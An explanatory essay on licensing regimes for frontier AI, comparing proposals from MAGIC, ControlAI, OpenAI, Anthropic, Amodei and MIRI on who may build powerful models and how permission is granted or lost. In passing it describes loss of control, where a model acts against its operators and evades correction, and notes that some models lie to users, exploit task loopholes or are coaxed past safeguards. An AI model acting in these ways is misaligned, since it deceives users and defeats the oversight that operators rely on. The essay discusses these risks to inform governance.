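# Choosing which developers may build powerful AI under a licensing regime: trust, verification and discretion

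## What would it mean to license frontier AI and exempt some developers?

A licensing regime for frontier AI forbids anyone to build the most capable AI systems, or in some versions to release them, without prior permission from a public authority. Governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking in this way. For AI, such a regime would divide companies into exempted developers, which may build systems that the law forbids to others, and barred developers, which may not. The three American states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois) require developers to write and publish safety procedures, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*, but leave the decision to build to the company.

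### Frontier systems and their builders

A frontier system is at least as capable as the most capable existing systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that put licensing forward as an option, defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns from a broad body of data and adapts to many tasks. The word "could" matters because a regulator may have to act before anyone knows what a model can do. The definition also leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery program to look for highly toxic molecules, and it returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such a tool to more targeted law.

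Nobody can tell from the plan for a model whether it will be dangerous, so lawmakers use a measurable proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later rounds of training in the count.

Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it seems to be getting rougher. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. The House of Representatives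 bill would make such a reduction awkward because it lets the Department of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. European rules set a lower threshold, as CSIS points out, and let officials designate smaller models directly.

Few organisations build frontier AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms build them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to let a federal testing body examine models before release. A licensing authority would know nearly every applicant by name, which makes both supervision and favouritism easier.

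### Why ask before anything exists

People who support licensing worry about misuse, loss of control and racing between developers. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Loss of control is when the model itself acts against the intentions of the people running it and evades their attempts to correct it. Developers name these dangers themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, lists cyber offence, biological misuse and autonomy among the concerns that current systems are beginning to raise.

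*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of both risks depends on which safeguards a developer installs, how it tests them, and whether it will hold a model back when something looks wrong. If that is right, choosing who may build powerful AI is one way to reduce the risks. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which would be among the first applicants for a license.

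Competition weakens the incentive to be careful. A developer that spends months on safety tests may lose customers to one that skips them, and its caution doesn't protect anyone from the rival's model. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei argues the rules should bind every frontier company because a single defector would be enough to endanger the public.

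Fines and lawsuits also discourage carelessness, but they come after the harm. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this is too late for frontier models because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, users find ways around the safeguards on released models, and models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMa model, and within a week users had posted its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on several websites. The next month researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMa in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Their imitation fell short of the original, so it is weaker evidence of spread than the leak. A licence cannot undo a leak, which is the main reason to check a developer's security before it builds the model.

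### What a licence can attach to

Knowing that a company has a licence is of little use without knowing what the licence covers. An authority could approve the developer as an organisation, after reviewing its security, management and risk assessment procedures. ControlAI, a campaign group, calls for developer licences that apply before, during and after development. Alternatively, the authority could approve particular activities one at a time.

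Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides AI development into assembling a computing cluster, training a model on it and deploying the result, and illustrates this with the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where frontier training takes place. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another before offering it to customers. Alternatively, a single licence at the outset could set conditions for the whole process. The authority could also license only release, and refuse a licence to any model whose training had been unsafe or insecure. But a rival state can then steal the model from a badly defended cluster before the developer ever applies.

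Internal use falls between training and release. A company can use a finished model on its own projects for months before any customer does, and according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems increasingly help to build their own next versions. Under the House of Representatives bill, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party whose main purpose is something other than developing or evaluating it. The bill covers internal use separately, by requiring large developers to publish how they decide on it. Stanton reports that Amodei wants to go further and give the government power to block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial release.

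Larkfield AI, an invented applicant, shows how the answers can differ. It has 200 staff and a good security record. It plans to use 8 × 10^25 operations in a first phase of training and another 3 × 10^25 in a second phase of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Neither phase reaches 10^26 operations alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26. If a licensing law counted compute as the House bill does, Larkfield would need permission while that total was still only planned.

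The authority approves Larkfield as a developer. It rejects the data centre where Larkfield has rented space, because the operator cannot show that it would stop an intruder from copying the weights, and Larkfield moves to a more secure one. The authority then approves the training run, on condition that outside testers examine a copy of the model partway through. The finished model turns out to give an amateur real help with dangerous pathogens, which nobody had forecast. Larkfield may use the model internally under restrictions, and may sell access through its own servers once filters block the dangerous biology. It may not publish the weights, since anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filters. Larkfield's exemption therefore covers building the model, but not releasing it in whatever form Larkfield chooses.

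### Licences, bans and carve-outs

The word "exemption" also covers different ways of obtaining one. A general licence is open to anyone who meets the published conditions. The American rules on the most dangerous biological agents and toxins are a fair model. Most people who possess these materials must register with the government, carry out security risk assessments and accept inspections. No quota limits the number of holders, but the cost of complying may, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations.

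A ban with named exceptions forbids everyone to build systems above some threshold, and then a statute or an official exempts particular organisations, perhaps one company or a government laboratory. At first this might admit the same five firms as a general licence would. But a sixth firm with better safeguards than those five could apply for a general licence, while under the ban it would have to persuade someone to change the list of exceptions.

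A carve-out exempts some developers from the rules entirely, usually for reasons that have little to do with trust. The most common reason is size. The House of Representatives bill would license private bodies to check developers, not the developers themselves, but its thresholds show how a size exemption can work. A frontier developer counts as "large" only if, over 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and also spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the only ones whose safety practices the licensed bodies assess, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money on frontier models but sold almost nothing would not count as "large". This may help start-ups, but it would also benefit a company that kept its best model for its own use.

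Governments can get exemptions too. The same bill excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Open-weight developers, who publish their weights for anyone to download, are another candidate for exemption. Anderljung and colleagues regard open models in general as an important public good because they cut costs and let academics study large systems. But they think developers should withhold the weights of potentially dangerous frontier models until they can show that release is safe. That distinction seems right, because published weights, unlike other forms of release, cannot be withdrawn.

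### Fixed rules and official discretion

Permission is rule-bound when the law sets the conditions in advance and anyone who meets them is entitled to it. It is discretionary when an official may grant, refuse or withdraw it without fixed criteria. In August, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", which would be close to pure discretion.

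The House of Representatives bill leans towards rules. Before licensing a checking body (an independent verification organisation, or IVO), the responsible official must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The official must revoke the licence on certain other findings, for instance that the plan is materially misleading or that new technology has made the body's methods obsolete. These rules still require a good deal of judgement. "Adequate" means good enough to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk, and mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Two conscientious officials could weigh a likely medical advance against a small chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack and reach opposite conclusions.

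There is a reasonable case for giving officials some discretion. Smith thinks speed may be the most important attribute of an AI regulator, which must react to breakthroughs that rule-makers did not anticipate. But the worry is that a company's permission will come to depend on its standing with whoever holds office. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for both a government power to block releases and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

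### History: the proposals of 2023

Licensing entered mainstream AI policy in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI openly advocated it, according to CSIS, and so did Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper by Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, set out a range of options from voluntary certification through fines to licensing. It reserved licensing, the strictest, for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. It suggested that requiring a licence to release a model would resemble ordinary practice in medicine. Requiring one to develop a model would be rarer but had precedents, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before testing. The paper also warned that governments without their own technical experts risked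 regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A summary under the same title, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, left open whether licensing was yet warranted or feasible, and called suspicion of the company co-authors "healthy". Washington then turned against AI regulation. Its interest revived in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, after which the White House briefly explored government review of models before release.

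### A forecast about systems that do not yet exist

An official who approves a developer before training must predict how the developer will behave with a system that does not exist yet. An official certifying an experimental aircraft can inspect it, but one licensing a training run must rely on the developer's plan, its promises, and its record with weaker models.

Part of the prediction concerns the model, and developers have some tools for this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first phase of training, can forecast the model's strength at that point. The measure does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Smith adds that even leading developers discover new capabilities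 and safety problems after training and release. Larkfield's regulator would not have learned about the pathogens from a good forecast of the model's general strength.

The rest of the prediction is about people, whose behaviour can't be extrapolated from a curve. A developer's good conduct with a model of modest value is weak evidence of how it will behave with one that rivals are months from matching or that an army wants. Organisations also change faster than licences do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Altman was back and five of the six directors had gone. An authority that had licensed OpenAI because of its board would have needed to repeat its assessment.

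Amodei invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people struggle to anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Officials would face this dilemma in choosing when to require a license. If they waited until a model was ready for release, they could test it before deciding, but by then a thief might have copied it, or the company might have used it to build a successor. They could prevent both by deciding before development, but they would have no model to test.

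## What systems of permission have been proposed?

Proposals made since 2023 range from allowing only one builder in the world to a compulsory government test with no failing result. Under some, an authority decides which organisations may build and bars the rest. Others admit anyone whose model passes an assessment, or let every developer build until it breaks a rule. An authority that judges only models can mostly ignore who runs the company behind them, so how much trust in developers matters depends on the system's design.

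### A single permitted builder

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty that would outlaw advanced AI development everywhere except at one institution. (A later draft treaty would exempt nobody.) AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. The argument for a monopoly is that a model can gain abilities quickly during training, so examining it afterwards may be too late. Intervening earlier requires constant oversight and the ability to stop a training run, which Hausenloy and colleagues think only a central facility can provide.

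To enforce the ban, signatory states would require cloud companies to refuse any training run above a compute cap. The suggested cap was 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the House of Representatives bill. States would verify one another's enforcement and use export controls to keep AI chips from countries that stayed out or cheated. Larkfield AI, the invented applicant, could not apply for permission for its planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, although its researchers could seek jobs at MAGIC. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would stay legal.

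As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the cap, barring more organisations each time. The paper cites an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model in 2023. If the cap kept falling as chips got cheaper, it would eventually restrict university laboratories, which are harder to monitor.

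Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move to stronger ones only after proving the first set safe. They would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and prison for leaking secrets. MAGIC would therefore screen individuals more closely than any of the later proposals do. The institution itself would get less scrutiny. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an agency to check that it uses the best safety techniques, but they set out no procedure for suspending MAGIC or removing its leaders, which is a large omission for a body with no rivals.

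The paper also considers a looser version, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction. This would allow more varied research but provide somewhat less security. Someone would also have to choose the laboratories, a problem that a monopoly avoids. The paper does not address whether states would agree to any of this.

### Licensing companies

National licensing is less drastic. In September 2023 the American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a one-page framework for an AI law. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment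 testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

Most of these conditions apply to the company, so the framework selects developers. It sets no quota, and any firm that kept up the four programmes could presumably qualify. But the framework is only a page long, and it gives no standard for judging whether a programme is good enough and no grounds for revoking a licence. Including facial recognition would also bring in many small firms, leaving the authority less time for the handful that build frontier systems.

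Two years later the same senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill doesn't restrict training, but nobody could deploy such a system without meeting the programme's obligations. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. According to LegisLetter, a site that summarises legislation, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would mainly have to cooperate with the programme, which includes providing detailed information about how they trained the system. Officials would not have to decide which companies deserve trust.

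ControlAI kept licensing and spread it along the supply chain. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for American lawmakers, describes three licences:

- A training licence for any developer planning to use more than 10^25 operations, which would have to present plans for managing risk and for shutting a dangerous system down.
- A compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and know their customers.
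- An application licence for anyone building a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval where the product closely resembles one already licensed.

A data centre at the compute threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore apply to sites too small to train a covered model alone in a reasonable time. That seems deliberate, or at least useful, because a developer could otherwise evade the rules by splitting a run among several small sites.

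ControlAI proposes selecting developers by their plans, but would prohibit even licence holders from building AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, or improves other AI. These bans would also apply to models below the compute thresholds.

A commission would run the regulator, with members nominated by the president, confirmed by the Senate and divided almost evenly between the parties. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model to be shut down. ControlAI suggests funding the system with fees from licensees, just as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies. But so few firms build frontier systems that the regulator would depend on a handful of very large payers, which could make it reluctant to refuse any of them a license.

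### Approving each model

Drug regulators focus mainly on the product, so in principle an unknown firm with a safe drug has the same chance of approval as a famous one. Carpenter (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a maker must run a minimum set of experiments and the government's permission depends partly or wholly on them.

*Certified Safe* (2024) develops this in detail for AI, based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Larkfield would first apply for a training authorisation, submitting a description of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities would develop, and proof that it had taken agreed security measures. The regulator would monitor training. During that time, the regulator and Larkfield would write a "certification basis", a list of requirements the model must meet before release,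 and Larkfield would plan an experiment for each requirement.

Suppose one item required that the model give amateurs no real help with dangerous pathogens. Larkfield's unfiltered model would fail. Larkfield could add filters and run the experiment again. If the model then met every requirement, the regulator would issue a card stating how Larkfield could legally deploy it. The regulator could still recall the model later, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024.

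This design admits any developer whose model passes the tests, but training must be authorised before there is a model to test. That authorisation depends on the company's security, so even a system built to judge products would first have to judge developers.

Carpenter argues that approval regulation, "simplistically applied", would fit frontier AI badly in four ways. First, the product is hard to define, because a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within weeks, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. Second, the uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible harms. Third, the risks may be transmissible. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but a pathogen designed with a model's help would harm people who had never used the model. Fourth, several companies may share the work, as in Microsoft's partnership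 with OpenAI, and it isn't obvious which of them should need approval.

ControlAI's three licences are one answer to the last problem. Uncertainty is harder to deal with, because a certification basis can only list dangers that somebody has thought of. *Certified Safe* says the major obstacles to its own scheme include writing a comprehensive list and designing reliable experiments for it. Carpenter does expect better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to ease some of these difficulties.

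The time a review takes is a practical obstacle. FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a new drug. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A review as long as the FDA's could erase the leader's advantage unless rivals also had to wait. It would also tempt a developer to use the unapproved model internally, a kind of evasion that *Certified Safe* lists first among its challenges.

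### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, but its June 2026 blueprint proposes compulsory testing without a licence. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, has enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would evaluate each model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

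OpenAI argues for restraint because a new institution should take on duties gradually and because evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper. The first reason is persuasive for a body still short of people and equipment. The blueprint also argues that representative government, not private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. Yet its rules would allow a company to read a report that its model was dangerous, publish a reply, and release the model the same day.

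In a close reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the test would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with their releases. A president or Congress that wanted to free developers from the test could do so by underfunding CAISI. The 1938 drug safety law also set a deadline, but it did let the FDA reject unsafe drugs. *Certified Safe* recounts that the agency had 60 days to do so, and that Congress strengthened the law in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, by extending the deadline to 180 days and requiring clinical trials.

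Developers would still undergo annual audits and remain liable for severe harms, although Khan notes that the blueprint states liability as a single principle and leaves others to write a workable standard. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. As worded, this rule requires only that a system be evaluated, whatever the result. The blueprint does not select developers and sets no standard that a model could fail.

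### Anthropic's framework

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework under which developers would not need permission to begin, but the government could stop a release. The duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory with almost no sales could therefore be covered because of its spending, though it would not count as large under the House bill. Larkfield, with 200 staff, might well stay below both financial thresholds and have no duties, however capable its model was.

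Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would have covered developers test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator to review it. Among the options for stopping unsafe models, a government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

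- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Every developer therefore has permission by default but can lose it. Three of the four violations concern the quality of the reporting and the last concerns danger, so the framework tests both conduct and models.

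Anthropic offers several ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and under another option it could not act on its own assessment of risk. That option would protect companies from a vindictive official, but it would also prevent the agency from acting against a model that its own scientists thought dangerous if the evaluator disagreed and had done its job properly.

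So much would depend on who picks the evaluator, and by default the developer does. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. If the agency is not allowed to form its own view, random assignment should be compulsory for the most capable models.

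### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, but added that harsher measures might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. By late November, Amodei had moved some way toward such measures, proposing a law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the developer, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule for pacing frontier development as a whole.

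*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the first four principles at length. A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the fifth principle, capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

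The last rule would partly select developers, since two companies with equally capable models could get different answers because one had better security. Apart from this rule, the principles leave every company near the frontier free to build until the government stops it.

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can remove contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. This is a fair objection to "unacceptable risk" as a legal test, and it applies equally to the certification basis and to ControlAI's review of risk plans. Lifland would still rather have a flawed official decide than let companies weigh the risks of their own work.

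The speed limit is the most novel part. After finishing a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. The rule would apply to every frontier developer, however trustworthy, so it would not involve choosing among them.

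Lifland estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain, and they assume a broader rule than Amodei's wording, which covers only significantly stronger models. Under that wording, a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. ControlAI's flat ban on AI that improves AI would close this gap, but read literally, it would also outlaw routine work such as using a model to write code for filtering data, which Amodei says AI companies have done for years.

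Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap between this and the recommended period to pressure from investors and competitors. If so, the gap is a reason to bind every developer by law, as Amodei proposes, rather than rely on any one company's restraint.

The two companies also disagree about regulation by American states. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and would not let compliance shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If states could exceed the federal minimum, a model with every federal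 permission it needed might still be unlawful in California.

### When the government is the builder

Most of these designs concern companies. An army that trained its own frontier system might not need a licence under the Hawley–Blumenthal framework or ControlAI's brief. The schemes that examine models are also written for firms. OpenAI's blueprint restricts federal agencies' use of AI but not their development of it.

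MAGIC is different because the treaty would outlaw all advanced development outside the consortium, including by member states. Its main enforcement tool, orders to commercial cloud companies, cannot stop a ministry that owns its data centres, so enforcing the ban against governments would depend on states inspecting one another. A national law that did not mention the government, and so exempted it, would leave the most powerful potential developer unchecked.

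### The designs compared

| Design | Forbidden by default | Who may build | Who decides, and on what test | Governments' own projects | How permission is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations anywhere else | One institution, selected by treaty | Member states set up MAGIC, which must prove its models safe before building stronger ones | Forbidden outside MAGIC | No procedure |
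| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, from Senator Blumenthal's office | Developing advanced general-purpose or high-risk models without a licence | Selected developers, with no quota | Independent body; four safety programmes | Not addressed | Not specified |
| Three licences, from ControlAI | Training above 10^25 operations without a licence; some abilities outright | Selected developers, within limits on their models | Independent regulator; plans for risk and shutdown | Not addressed | Expert board can shut a model down |
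| Approval of each model, from *Certified Safe* | Training above a large threshold, and then release, without approval | Any firm with adequate security; release if the model passes | Regulator; agreed experiments | Written for firms | Recall |
| Blueprint, from OpenAI | Public release before CAISI's evaluation or deadline | Anyone | Developer decides on release; no pass mark | Agencies may not use unevaluated systems | Cannot be lost; penalties for breaking reporting and safety duties |
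| Framework, from Anthropic | Nothing | Anyone | Agency, perhaps through a court; four violations | Written for companies | Ban on further releases until corrected; limits on existing models in extreme cases |
| Five principles, from Amodei | Using a much stronger model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days | Anyone the government has not blocked | Government, with licensed testers; unacceptable risk, and safety that matches capability | Written for companies | Government blocks training, internal use or release |

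## Should a few developers be allowed to build what others may not?

Exempting some developers from a ban makes sense only if they would build more safely than the rest, and if the ban would actually stop the rest. Some critics believe nobody can build the most powerful systems safely, and conclude that nobody should be allowed to. Others doubt that a ban can work for long, and warn that trying to enforce one would give too much power to the exempt developers.

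### Exempting nobody

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has published a detailed case for exempting nobody. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their argument runs roughly like this:

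1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill or permanently disempower everyone, and nobody could reverse that.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, a problem that researchers call alignment.
3. A licence does not give its holder this knowledge.
4. So nobody should build a superintelligence, with or without a licence, until researchers have solved the problem.

Scher and colleagues mention licensing and a joint international project as alternatives, but reject them because, they argue, nobody knows how to align powerful AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Their evidence for this is indirect. A model's goals come from an automated process that sets billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read the goals from those weights or edit them by hand. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users can still coax models into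 producing what their makers tried to prevent, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. This evidence doesn't prove that alignment will fail, but Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since society already takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The same reasoning counts against MAGIC, the single treaty-run laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to exempt from the treaty's compute cap. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is surely safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own critical projects, and it is hard to say why they shouldn't. If the cap is high enough that nobody can be sure, exceeding it isn't safe for MAGIC either, because guards and background checks do not align a model. It is also easier to persuade a rival state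 to accept a limit that binds everyone than one that exempts somebody else.

This dilemma overlooks models that are probably harmless but might not be. Any cap set without knowing where the danger begins leaves a wide range of such models above it, and how a developer builds them could matter a great deal. A developer that tests a model partway through training, keeps it off the internet and stops at the first bad sign runs less risk than one that does none of this, even if neither knows how to align a superintelligence. But these precautions help only if the bad signs come early enough. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only once models are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a careful developer might see nothing wrong until it was too late.

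A careful developer could also use moderately capable AI to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The developer would also need the AIs doing this research to be aligned already, or would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. These are good reasons not to rely on the plan, but weaker reasons for a decades-long halt, because alignment researchers learn partly by experimenting on capable models, and a long halt would limit what they could study.

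### What the draft agreement would permit

The MIRI draft would not end AI development. It would permit:

- running existing models on monitored chips, including the 50 to 100 that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025
- training with up to 10^22 operations without approval, which would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week
- training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve in writing and the developer uses only techniques on an approved list
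- further training of existing models with up to 10^23 operations, subject to the same approval above 10^22
- research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks

Larkfield AI's planned training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be 110 times the cap. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took three times the cap to train.

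The draft's exemptions apply to activities instead of developers. Its technical body could authorise training above 10^24 operations for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same caps but would require a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for such an exemption. It would also let a mid-sized run go ahead if the agency had not responded within 30 days. The MIRI draft would let either superpower's inspectors refuse any mid-sized run in any member country, and does not limit their grounds for refusing.

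Lifting the halt would not necessarily leave everyone free to build. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution as one possible condition for lifting it. They therefore disagree with MAGIC's supporters partly about timing. They might accept a single exempted builder, but only after alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems.

The permission to run existing models is now the most outdated provision. Scher and colleagues allowed it because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence by themselves. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Anthropic's 2026 account of AI systems helping to build their successors suggests that this point is now much closer.

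### Permitting a few

The best argument for permitting a few developers is that if somebody is going to build frontier systems anyway, it seems better for the builders to be few and careful. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will to adopt their agreement does not exist, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei argues that care reduces the risk, and having fewer builders should reduce racing and leave thieves with fewer targets.

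In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examined the claims about racing and theft. The paper compares one project with several, a more extreme choice than licensing five firms instead of ten, but the same forces apply.

A single Western project would have no Western rival to race. Teams inside it might still compete, though, and regulation could slow a race between several firms without merging them. Competition can improve safety by giving rivals a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Forethought concluded that the overall effect on racing with China was unclear. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause,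 but it might also prompt China to pool its own, and a large bureaucracy could waste the advantage.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* reached a similar conclusion about theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready. A reader of the forum version objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project or, by dividing the effort, an independent one-in-three chance of robbing each of three. With three projects, the thief gets at least one model about 70% of the time. The obvious remedy is to hold every exempted developer to a high security standard, which does not require reducing their number to one.

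### How risk changes with the number of builders

Another invented example helps separate the argument about numbers from the argument about ignorance. Suppose each permitted developer has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five developers causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single developer.

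Now suppose that all developers use the same alignment method, and that there is a 2% chance it doesn't work. Either all of them fail or none do, so the risk is 2% whether there is one developer or five, and the only way to remove it is to have no developers. In an intermediate case, there might be a 1% chance that the shared method fails and a separate 1% chance that each developer makes its own mistake.

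| Permitted developers | Independent failures | Half shared, half independent | Fully shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 2.0% |

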